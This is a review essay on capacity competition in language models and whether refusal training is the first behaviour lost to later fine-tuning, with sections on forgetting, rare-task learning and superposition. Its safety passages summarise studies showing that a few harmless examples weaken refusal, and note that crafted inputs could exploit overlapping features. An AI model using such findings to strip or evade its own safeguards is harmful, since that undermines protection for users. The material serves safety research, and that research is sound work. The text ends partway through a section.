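# Capacity competition between behaviours and the robustness of safety training

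## Capacity, safety training and what "degrading first" means

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, uses the same set of numbers for everything it does, including translating French, writing code and refusing a request for help with a poison. Each of these is a behaviour, which here means anything that training has taught a model to do. Capacity competition occurs when giving one behaviour more of a model's limited capacity leaves less for another. Interference is the harm that training or using one behaviour does to another because the two share parts of the network.

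Late in training, and with little data, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so refusal might be the first behaviour to degrade when someone retrains or compresses the model. Many experiments show that refusal fails easily, but far fewer show that a lack of capacity is the reason.

### How training produces behaviours

The numbers are the model's parameters, and a mid-sized model has several billion of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A loss function scores the prediction: the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient update moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that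 lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

This rule does not protect the abilities the parameters already support. An update computed on French text also shifts parameters that the model needs for code, and the loss on that text does not measure the damage.

Training runs in stages. Pretraining applies the rule to trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and gives the model its languages and most of its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing text. Training from human preferences uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people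 prefer. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Many recent recipes add a last round of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule-based checker replaces the reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes.

Safety training happens mostly in the fine-tuning and preference stages. Developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the ordinary data and train the model on both with the same loss. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusal pairs making up about 5% of the fine-tuning data are often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

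Most companies do not publish their training data, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. Its chat variant, Olmo 3 Instruct, was then fine-tuned on 45.4 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning and 3.4 billion tokens of direct answers. Safety prompts made up about 4% of the prompts in the reasoning set, 5% in the direct-answer set (110,295 of 2,152,112) and 10% in the preference data. If safety examples are of average length, those in the two fine-tuning sets total about 2 billion tokens, or one for every 3,000 tokens of pretraining. Refusals are usually shorter than worked mathematics, so the true share is probably smaller.

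Later training stages can also weaken or strengthen previously trained safety behaviour without targeting it. The final reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 Instruct used general chat, mathematics and code, and the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 89.9 to 87.6. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 over the corresponding stage, and reached 83.6 when the developers extended the run.

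### Three meanings of capacity

A model's capacity can mean its number of parameters, its number of internal dimensions, or the number of bits of knowledge it stores. The internal dimensions are the entries in the list of numbers that the network holds at each step of its computation. In a model with seven billion parameters, this list is typically a few thousand numbers long, and its length limits how many properties of the text the network can represent without overlap. Networks do let properties overlap, which is called superposition. At 16 bits each, seven billion parameters fill about 14 gigabytes, which is an upper limit on what the model could store, though it may hold much less knowledge than that.

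The three can change separately. Pruning, which deletes individual weights, reduces the number of working parameters and can do so without changing the dimensions. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits.

Bits are the hardest to measure, because nobody can read a model's knowledge off its file size. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition. Let C(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches some chosen score on task T, and C(T | θ) the length of the shortest one that may also use the parameters θ of a trained model. The information that the model contains about the task is then the saving:

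I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

No procedure can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers built short programs from compressed training data, small add-on weights or prompts. The length of the shortest successful program gave an upper bound on C(T | θ). The tasks covered school mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

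That is almost nothing compared with 14 gigabytes. Refusal was not among these tasks, but if it is like them, it needs so few extra bits that a model is unlikely to lose it for lack of bits. The result leaves the other two meanings open. A short program can switch on a behaviour that occupies many dimensions while it runs, and ordinary fine-tuning may change billions of parameters to install a behaviour that a few kilobytes could describe.

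### Three ways to lose a behaviour

Suppose a model refused harmful requests last month and now answers them. The model may not have had enough capacity to hold refusal together with everything else its developers asked of it. Or it may have had room for both, but later updates overwrote the parameters that produced refusal. Or the knowledge behind refusal may still be there, but a small disturbance cut its connection to the output. Only the first of these is capacity competition in the strict sense.

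Severe overwriting is called catastrophic forgetting, an idea that comes from research on human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving the number two. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. In a second experiment, they used two lists of paired items. The network learned both lists readily when it trained on them together, but when it trained on one after the other, it forgot almost all of the first. Changing the number of internal units, changing the step size and freezing some of the connections did not fix the problem. Roger Ratcliff reported similar forgetting in small and larger networks in 1990, and found that adding units did not help.

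Training the network on both lists together showed that it had room for both, so the forgetting came from the order of training. The same check works on a modern model. If the model can learn two behaviours together and loses one only when they are trained in sequence, lack of room doesn't explain the loss. Three other observations help distinguish the causes.

| Cause | Cost of relearning | Effect of a larger model | Signs inside the model |
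|---|---|---|---|
| No room | High, and something else gets worse | The loss shrinks or disappears | Little trace of the behaviour |
| Overwriting | Close to the cost of learning it the first time | Extra room alone is no cure | Little trace of the behaviour |
| Disturbed access | A few examples, with little harm elsewhere | No clear prediction | The signal remains but no longer controls the output |

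Varying model size is the weakest of these tests. Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than capacity, and those other differences may be why the same fine-tuning disturbs them less.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. It suggests two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, neither of which requires the model to have run out of capacity.

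Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the cause more directly. They measured refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely according to an automated judge. After 100 harmless examples had weakened refusal in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 10 safety examples brought the rate back to zero. Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" recovered part of the refusal without changing the parameters. In a weakened Llama model, a signal favouring refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a signal favouring compliance grew larger.

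All of that points to disturbed access. Relearning from so few examples may be weak evidence for this, though, because refusal takes few examples to teach in the first place. In the same experiments, 256 safety examples brought both models' attack success rate to zero, but both had already had safety training from their makers. A fairer comparison would be with the amount of training needed to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. The diagnosis may also depend on how much training follows. After 5,000 harmless examples, the models' general knowledge scores had also dropped sharply, which Guo and colleagues interpret as catastrophic forgetting. Even then, 50 safety examples restored refusal.

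### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether safety degrades first requires comparing it with at least one other behaviour under the same disturbance, such as the same fine-tuning data for the same number of steps or the same compression at the same strength. The other behaviour should also come from the same stage of training and a similar amount of data, because a skill practised throughout pretraining will probably outlast any habit learned from a few thousand examples. Refusal might degrade before arithmetic, for example, simply because the model learned it later.

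Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, come close to this standard. They started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, before any chat training, cut every dataset to 2,261 examples, and put most of the tasks into the same question-and-answer form. Then they trained the model on pairs of tasks in both orders, safety before skill and skill before safety, and averaged three runs of each. Performance usually fell more on the safety task. But the two tasks faced different disturbances, since safety was followed by training on a skill, and the skill by training on safety. The result would look the same if the skill data simply moved the parameters further than the safety data did.

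The strength of Guo and colleagues' study is that it put models trained to refuse, and models trained on science questions or on recalling news articles, through the same 100 harmless examples. Refusal degraded far more than the other skills. But in three of the four comparisons (two models, two skills), the initial training had added little skill that could be lost. Llama's score on the science questions, for example, fell from 92.6 to 90.9 when it was trained on them. Only Qwen's news recall had gained much, rising from 32.1 to 39.4, and it kept most of that gain, ending at 37.9 after the harmless examples. Only this comparison favours the view that refusal is unusually fragile.

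Then there is the matter of scale. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, point out that studies of compression disagree about what fails first, and that these studies varied the damage, the tasks and the scoring rule all at once. The task that looks fragile is usually one where the model must write out the exact answer. The task that looks robust is usually multiple choice, where guessing alone earns 25 to 50%. Their remedy is to measure each score from its own floor, the score that a model would get with none of the ability in question, and to take the undamaged score as the ceiling:

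share retained = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

A value of 1 means that the behaviour is intact, and 0 means that the model does no better than the floor. Some results from Ung and colleagues show that this choice of scale matters a good deal. In the table, ToxiGenQA is a safety task in which the model judges whether a statement is toxic. CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday reasoning, and ARC tests school science. The floor is 50% for ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0, which have two possible answers, and 25% for ARC, which has four.

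| Task learned first | Task learned second | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 91.2 | 53.1 | 38.1 | 0.08 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 61.1 | 51.8 | 9.3 | 0.16 |
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 91.2 | 84.3 | 6.9 | 0.83 |
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 77.2 | 77.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

ToxiGenQA lost four times as many points as CommonsenseQA 2.0. Measured from the score expected by guessing, both lost nearly everything, and the gap between 0.08 and 0.16 is too small to be reliable because CommonsenseQA 2.0 began only 11 points above guessing, so a one-point error in its later score changes its share by 0.09. In the pairing with ARC, the safety task does lose more on either measure. Ung and colleagues also report a relative measure, which divides the points lost by the earlier score without subtracting the guessing score.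 It puts the first loss in the table at 42%, although 92% of the ability above guessing had gone.

Refusal has no guessing rate to use as a floor. A floor of zero assumes that a model without safety training never refuses anything, so the same model's refusal rate before that training is a better choice. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, and only a test on harmless requests would reveal the problem.

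On this scale, one behaviour degrades before another if its share retained falls sooner as the same disturbance grows stronger. Detecting this requires measurements at several strengths, because a mild disturbance may change neither behaviour and a severe one may reduce both to the floor, as nearly happened with ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0.

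## How joint training shares out capacity between common and rare tasks

A behaviour can only degrade if the model learned it, and a model trained on a mixture of tasks does not learn all of them equally well. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out which tasks a small network does not learn, first in a network simple enough to analyse on paper and then in language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Capacity in their theory is a number of dimensions, while the studies of factual knowledge discussed below measure it in bits.

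A small model might do worse than a large one only because it learns more slowly, in which case more data would close the gap. Huang and colleagues begin with a reason to doubt this. Researchers commonly fit a model's loss L with a formula in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but the middle one is unchanged. At α ≈ 0.46, a value from earlier work, doubling the number of parameters reduces the middle term by about 27%. The argument assumes the fitted curve holds far outside the range where anyone has measured it. Huang and colleagues concede it may not, and use the formula only as motivation. The formula also doesn't show which tasks the small model fails to learn.

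### The utility rule

The simplified network trains on a mixture of regression tasks, and task k makes up a fraction π_k of the examples. Each task depends on its own set of input features, which no other task shares. Feature j of task k has a strength λ_kj, the error the network makes on that task if it does not represent the feature. The network compresses every input into N numbers, where N is the network's width, and a separate read-out for each task makes the prediction from those numbers.

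Missing a feature costs λ whenever its task comes up, so the average cost over the mixture is frequency times strength:

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. They prove that keeping the N features with the largest utilities, whichever tasks they belong to, gives the lowest possible loss. The remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the features left out.

Suppose two tasks each have features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The table ranks the features for two mixtures.

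| Width at which the feature enters | Utility when the tasks make up 95% and 5% | Utility when they make up 85% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1: 0.950 | Common task, feature 1: 0.850 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2: 0.238 | Common task, feature 2: 0.213 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3: 0.106 | Rare task, feature 1: 0.150 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4: 0.059 | Common task, feature 3: 0.094 |
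| 5 | Rare task, feature 1: 0.050 | Common task, feature 4: 0.053 |

In the 95/5 mixture, a network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. It uses its fourth dimension to remove only about 4% of the common task's total error. The same dimension would have removed 61% of the rare task's error, but the common task comes up 19 times as often. Trained on the rare task alone, the same network would have captured about 87% of it, so the network can represent the rare task but the mixture prevents it from being learned. Adding one dimension to the network or raising the rare task's share to 15% is enough for the network to begin learning it.

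A task's complexity matters as well as its frequency. If a task's strengths fall off slowly, its signal is spread over many features, each with low utility. In one set of runs, Huang and colleagues varied the number of features needed to cover 90% of a task's signal from 2 to 12, with the rarest tasks needing the most. The order of learning no longer followed frequency alone, but ranking features by utility still predicted the loss on each task.

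The rule describes the best possible network, which training might not find, but trained networks came close to it in mixtures of 32 tasks. When each task had a single feature, networks began to learn the k-th most common task at a width of about k. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, but error on the tasks the networks had not learned stayed near that of a network that always guesses the average.

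### Learning a rare task and losing it again

A rare task also has to survive the long stretches of training in which it does not appear. Huang and colleagues show that common tasks can only move the network through the part of their signal that it has not yet captured, which they call the residual:

size of the common-task gradient ≤ 2 × √(largest common utility × residual)

A wider network fits the common tasks better, so both the residual and this limit shrink. If the strengths fall as in the example, quadrupling the width cuts the residual to roughly a quarter and the limit to roughly half.

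This is only an upper limit. Once a narrow network has found its best N common features, updates from the common tasks also average to zero, even though a large residual remains. When a rare example turns one of the network's dimensions towards a rare feature, the network loses part of a common feature, and the next common examples turn the dimension back. Huang and colleagues prove that the rare feature can stay only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature in the network. In the 95/5 mixture, the rare feature has a utility of 0.050. At width 4 the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.059, so the rare feature can't stay. At width 5 the weakest common feature would have a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature takes its place.

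They also give the smallest possible case, one neuron shared by two tasks. A rare example tilts the neuron slightly towards the rare task. With step size η, each common example then shrinks the tilt by a factor of about 1 − 2η, so after G common examples the fraction left is about

e^(−2ηG)

At a step size of 0.01, training on a hundred common examples leaves less than 14% of what the network learned from the rare example. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron specialised in a different task, and the network retained the rare task.

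To test this in larger networks, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch. They varied the gap from 64 to 1,280 steps while keeping the total number of rare examples the same. Longer gaps worsened performance on the rare task at every width, but far more in narrow networks, which learned some of the task from each batch of rare examples and then lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough to improve from one such batch to the next. Performance on the common tasks hardly changed.

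Limited capacity and overwriting are therefore hard to separate within a single training mixture. Common-task updates repeatedly overwrite what the network has learned about the rare task because the network has no spare dimension for it.

### Planted tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then used the OLMo code to train language models of five sizes, from a nominal 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain already. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens precede a label that depends on which has the higher value. In the modular addition task, two tokens precede a third whose value is the sum of theirs, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000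 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model could not pass by memorising.

The planted examples appeared at rates from roughly 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches (frequencies of 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the paper). Larger models learned rarer tasks and did better on the unseen pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models trained on frequent examples showed grokking, a late jump from memorising answers to using a general method.

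The most useful comparison is between loss on the comparison task and loss on ordinary text. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of every size followed roughly the same curve, so small models behaved like large ones that learned more slowly. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the small models left that curve one after another and levelled off. A shortage of capacity should produce this pattern, which appeared only when the task was rare enough.

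The researchers also looked for interference in the gradients. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and computed the overall direction in which the comparison task would move a selected set of neurons in the first layer. They then compared this direction with the gradient from all the other text using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The harm comes from the variation in the small model, where ordinary text moves the task neurons back and forth for reasons unrelated to the task. A steady positive similarity would, if anything, help the comparison task. This measurement covers one task and one group of neurons, so it is weaker evidence than the loss curves.

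In the simplified theory, each feature has its own direction, but in real language models feature directions can overlap. The OLMo runs therefore support the theory's predictions without confirming every step of it. Huang and colleagues did not vary complexity in these runs because they had no good way to define it for natural tasks.

### Thresholds for learning facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) independently found a similar pattern in factual knowledge a year earlier. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and counted how many facts a model could complete exactly. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the mixture or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies went from almost nothing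 at 30% to about 80% accuracy at 40%. More training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

A share of 20% does not sound rare, but 320,000 people divide it between them, and learning one person's birthday does nothing for the next. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as someone packing a knapsack. Let r be the biographies' share of the mixture, p the frequency of each fact within them, and M the model's capacity in bits. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, it is worth storing the facts only when

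r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

The left side is the saving from one more bit about biographies, and the right side is the saving from one more bit about web text. This is the same utility rule, applied to bits instead of dimensions. A model with enough room for every biography may therefore store none of them, because each bit saves more when used for web text.

The formula predicts how rare a fact can be before a model of a given size fails to learn it. In experiments, this threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The predicted exponent was 1.28. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points, so the effect extends beyond memorised facts.

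In one experiment, removing half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeating the rest more often raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37%. When 62.5% of the biographies were kept instead of half, accuracy was again near zero. The frequency of each biography can explain these results, but total exposure to biographies can't.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and Elazar, 2026) reports a comparable effect in models with a fixed size of 163 million parameters. Models trained on few examples of a comparison task never learned it, while those trained on many first used a shortcut based on how common each entity was, then moved directly to the correct solution.

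Whole domains of text also appear to compete for capacity. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) assume that all domains share basic skills and that their specialised skills compete for the remaining capacity. They fitted a formula based on this assumption to some of 64 one-billion-parameter models, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains, and predicted the losses of the others with an average error of 2.06%. The best earlier formula was only slightly less accurate, with an error of 2.21%, but it needed 595 fitted numbers compared with their 51. A good fit can't show that limited capacity causes the pattern, because any other mechanism that produced curves of the same shape would fit equally well.

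Evidence from released models is weaker. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. This is a correlation, since no experimenter controlled what the models trained on, but it is in the direction expected from the experiments.

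### How many bits a parameter holds

A model's capacity to store knowledge can be measured. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies until the models stopped improving, and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that this figure drops to 1 bit if the model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

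The number of bits a model can store per parameter also depends on the material. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for random labels. Basareh and colleagues trained small networks on random three-part facts and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger datasets. They also found that the number of facts a one-layer network can hold grows exponentially with its width. But their networks had a separate table entry for every entity, and on the largest dataset that table held 99% of the parameters, so the exponential growth is probably weak evidence about how much an ordinary language model can store in total.

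Numerical precision has only a small effect on capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter still held after rounding to 8-bit numbers. Very low precision during training may matter more. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that 4-bit training slowed the learning of rare facts, though only in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

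At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model holds about 1.75 gigabytes of knowledge, an eighth of its file size at 16 bits. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up much of this capacity, leaving far less room for arbitrary facts than the parameter count suggests. Refusal would still fit easily if it needs as few extra bits as the tasks that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested. However, competition could prevent the model from learning refusal, as it did with the biographies in Gu and colleagues' work, if the training data made each bit more useful for learning something else.

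### From rare tasks to refusals

If refusals were a rare ingredient of pretraining, the theory would predict that small models learn them badly or not at all. If the safety prompts in Olmo 3's direct-answer data were scattered evenly over its pretraining text, they would come up once every 53 million tokens, slightly less often than the rarest task that Huang and colleagues planted. (A refusal is longer than three tokens, so each one would probably teach more.)

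But developers mostly teach refusal in the later stages, where it is fairly common, at about 5% of the examples. Huang and colleagues did not study safety behaviours, but they chose tasks that every network in their theory could learn in isolation, to reflect the finding that later training can teach small models what pretraining left out. A late safety stage is therefore a way to avoid the competition they describe. It may make the model forget some of what it learned earlier, though. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) found that models already close to capacity could absorb new information only by overwriting old information.

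The theory also fits refusal poorly because it assumes that tasks share nothing, whereas recognising a request for a poison recipe draws on chemistry and ordinary language that the model already learned in pretraining. It also matters whether the model learns refusal as one rule or many. If it is one rule, every safety example adds to its frequency. If the model learns a separate habit for each kind of harm, those habits split that frequency, as the biographies do, and a small model should refuse the common kinds of harmful request but miss the unusual ones. A test would vary the share of refusals within one mixture, at several model sizes, and compare refusal with an equally rare skill. None of the studies above included refusals in its mixture.

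The theory predicts more about what happens after safety training stops. Later fine-tuning on harmless data contains no refusals, so the frequency and utility of refusal are both zero. Refusal should then be among the first behaviours lost if the new data needs the dimensions it occupies, but the theory gives no reason for it to be lost if the model has dimensions to spare. Larger models retained a rare task for longer between examples of it, so they might also retain refusal for longer, which a later section discusses. However, a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain why 100 harmless examples weakened refusal in Guo and colleagues' experiments, because so few examples could hardly fill a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

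## Many features in few dimensions: superposition and interference

Superposition lets a network hold more than one feature per dimension, the limit in Huang and colleagues' theory, but features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Capacity here is again measured in dimensions, although the number of parameters becomes the limit when a network has to compute with its features as well as store them.

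### The toy model

The standard account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review it along with the work that followed. The toy network receives a list of feature values, squeezes them into a shorter list and tries to rebuild the original:

hidden = W × input

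output = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden + bias)

Column i of the matrix W, written w_i, is the direction of feature i. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output zero for the other, at an average error of p. Or it could store one feature as +1 and the other as −1. ReLU recovers either feature when it appears alone. The network fails only when both appear, because they cancel and it gets both wrong, so the average error is 2p².

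If each feature appears 1% of the time, sharing a dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If each appears 60% of the time, sharing raises the error from 0.6 to 0.72. Sharing reduces the error only when each feature appears less than half the time, or less than a third of the time if the network fills in the missing feature with its average instead of zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained larger versions while varying how often features appeared and how heavily the loss weighted each one. The networks gave some features their own dimension, put others in shared directions and dropped the rest. Rare features shared dimensions because they seldom appeared together. When features appeared often, sharing caused too much interference, and the most important features each got their own dimension.

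### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The product w_i · w_j measures the overlap between two directions and is zero when they are at right angles. A feature's overlap with itself is its squared length. The numerator is the square of that overlap, and the denominator adds up the feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. Capacity therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the capacities of all the features sum to at most the number of dimensions.

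Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Each overlaps the other two by −1/2, so its capacity is

1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Features in Elhage and colleagues' trained networks cluster at fractions like this one.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
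| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

Scherlis and colleagues then worked out how a network should divide its dimensions among features to minimise loss. A feature's marginal gain is the fall in loss from giving it slightly more capacity. If two features each had part of a dimension and their marginal gains differed, moving capacity to the one with the larger gain would lower the loss, so at the best allocation all features with partial shares have the same marginal gain. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal gain is still above this common level when it has one, and gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below that level even when it has none.

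They solved this exactly for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. If v_i is the importance of feature i, its best capacity is

C_i = ((k − 1) × v_i/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The formula applies when k, the kurtosis, is above 3. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero: a feature that is active one time in five, with a fixed size and a random sign, has k = 5.

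With four such features and two dimensions, λ comes out at 4.

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 128 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 32 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

If the importance of the last feature rises from 1 to 3, the three weaker features get 1/3 of a dimension each. The middle two therefore lose a third of their capacity, although nothing about them has changed. This is capacity competition in the strict sense. Capacity is divided more gradually than under the all-or-nothing utility rule, but the least important features still get none. If the features are active at least a third of the time, k is 3 or less and the all-or-nothing pattern returns.

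The exact numbers depend on assuming a simple network and independent features. The argument about marginal gains is more general, since it assumes only that extra capacity never hurts and that the network can realise any allocation of capacity within the limits.

### When overlap does harm

Overlapping directions don't always cause errors. Suppose only one feature of the triangle is active, with strength 1. The network reads 1 for that feature and −1/2 for the other two, and ReLU removes the negative readings, so the output is exactly right. If two features are active with strength 1, each reads only 1/2. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the hidden numbers are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

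When only one feature is active, interference creates false readings for absent features, which a nonlinear step can often remove. Interference between active features distorts their values or destroys the information, and is much harder to repair, but it is also rarer. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs appear together in one input in 10,000.

The nonlinear step is essential. Shi and colleagues show that, for two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder accounts for only half the variation in each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A negative bias can remove small false positives, but it also weakens genuine signals.

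Small overlaps between features can add up. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 internal dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own output direction, so at least some of those directions must overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so one feature would shift the reading of an unrelated one by less than 2% of the first feature's strength. Sixty-four such features with random signs would shift it by about an eighth, and if all 64 pushed the same way, the shift would be as large as a genuine signal. Ordinary text would seldom align them this way, but someone choosing the input to cause a failure might.

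### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to combine features into new ones. To refuse a dangerous request, for example, it might combine "asks for instructions" with "concerns a poison". Combining two features takes far more resources than storing them.

If only a fixed number of features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. The required width depends mainly on the number of active features, k. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reading all the active features with one linear map requires a width of roughly k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation requires roughly k.

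For computation, Shi and colleagues cite a limit that Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024. Adler and Shavit considered a network design that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, each of which is 1 only when two particular inputs are both active. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, a network of width m can handle a list no longer than about

m² / log m

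A layer connecting m numbers to m others has m² parameters, so the limit is the number of parameters. The paper's own construction nearly reaches this limit.

A network that only has to compute one particular function can sometimes do much better. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed one that computes every pairwise AND of d inputs, about d²/2 of them, with a width that grows roughly as the square root of d. But such results describe only how the width grows, and can omit enormous factors. In another of their constructions, the width grows as the eighth power of log d, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

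Training may not find these designs, and Shi and colleagues describe a case where researchers first thought it had. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features. The loss was lower than if the network had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested real computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side connection that had mixed the features together in the target, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed task. With ordinary squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more steeply, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and handled every feature, though with weakened outputs.

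There is direct evidence that sharing neurons lowers accuracy in small networks. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-neuron network on a logic task with eight conditions, each depending on four inputs. It reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron into two and divided its inputs between the pair, keeping the number of non-zero parameters the same. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random and to 99.4% when they kept the inputs to each condition together. Widening also helped image classifiers. Two networks with the same number of non-zero parameters can therefore differ in how much their features interfere. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network used in language models.

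### The dispute over real networks

In late 2026, researchers began to argue openly about how much superposition there is in large models. Much of the early evidence for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

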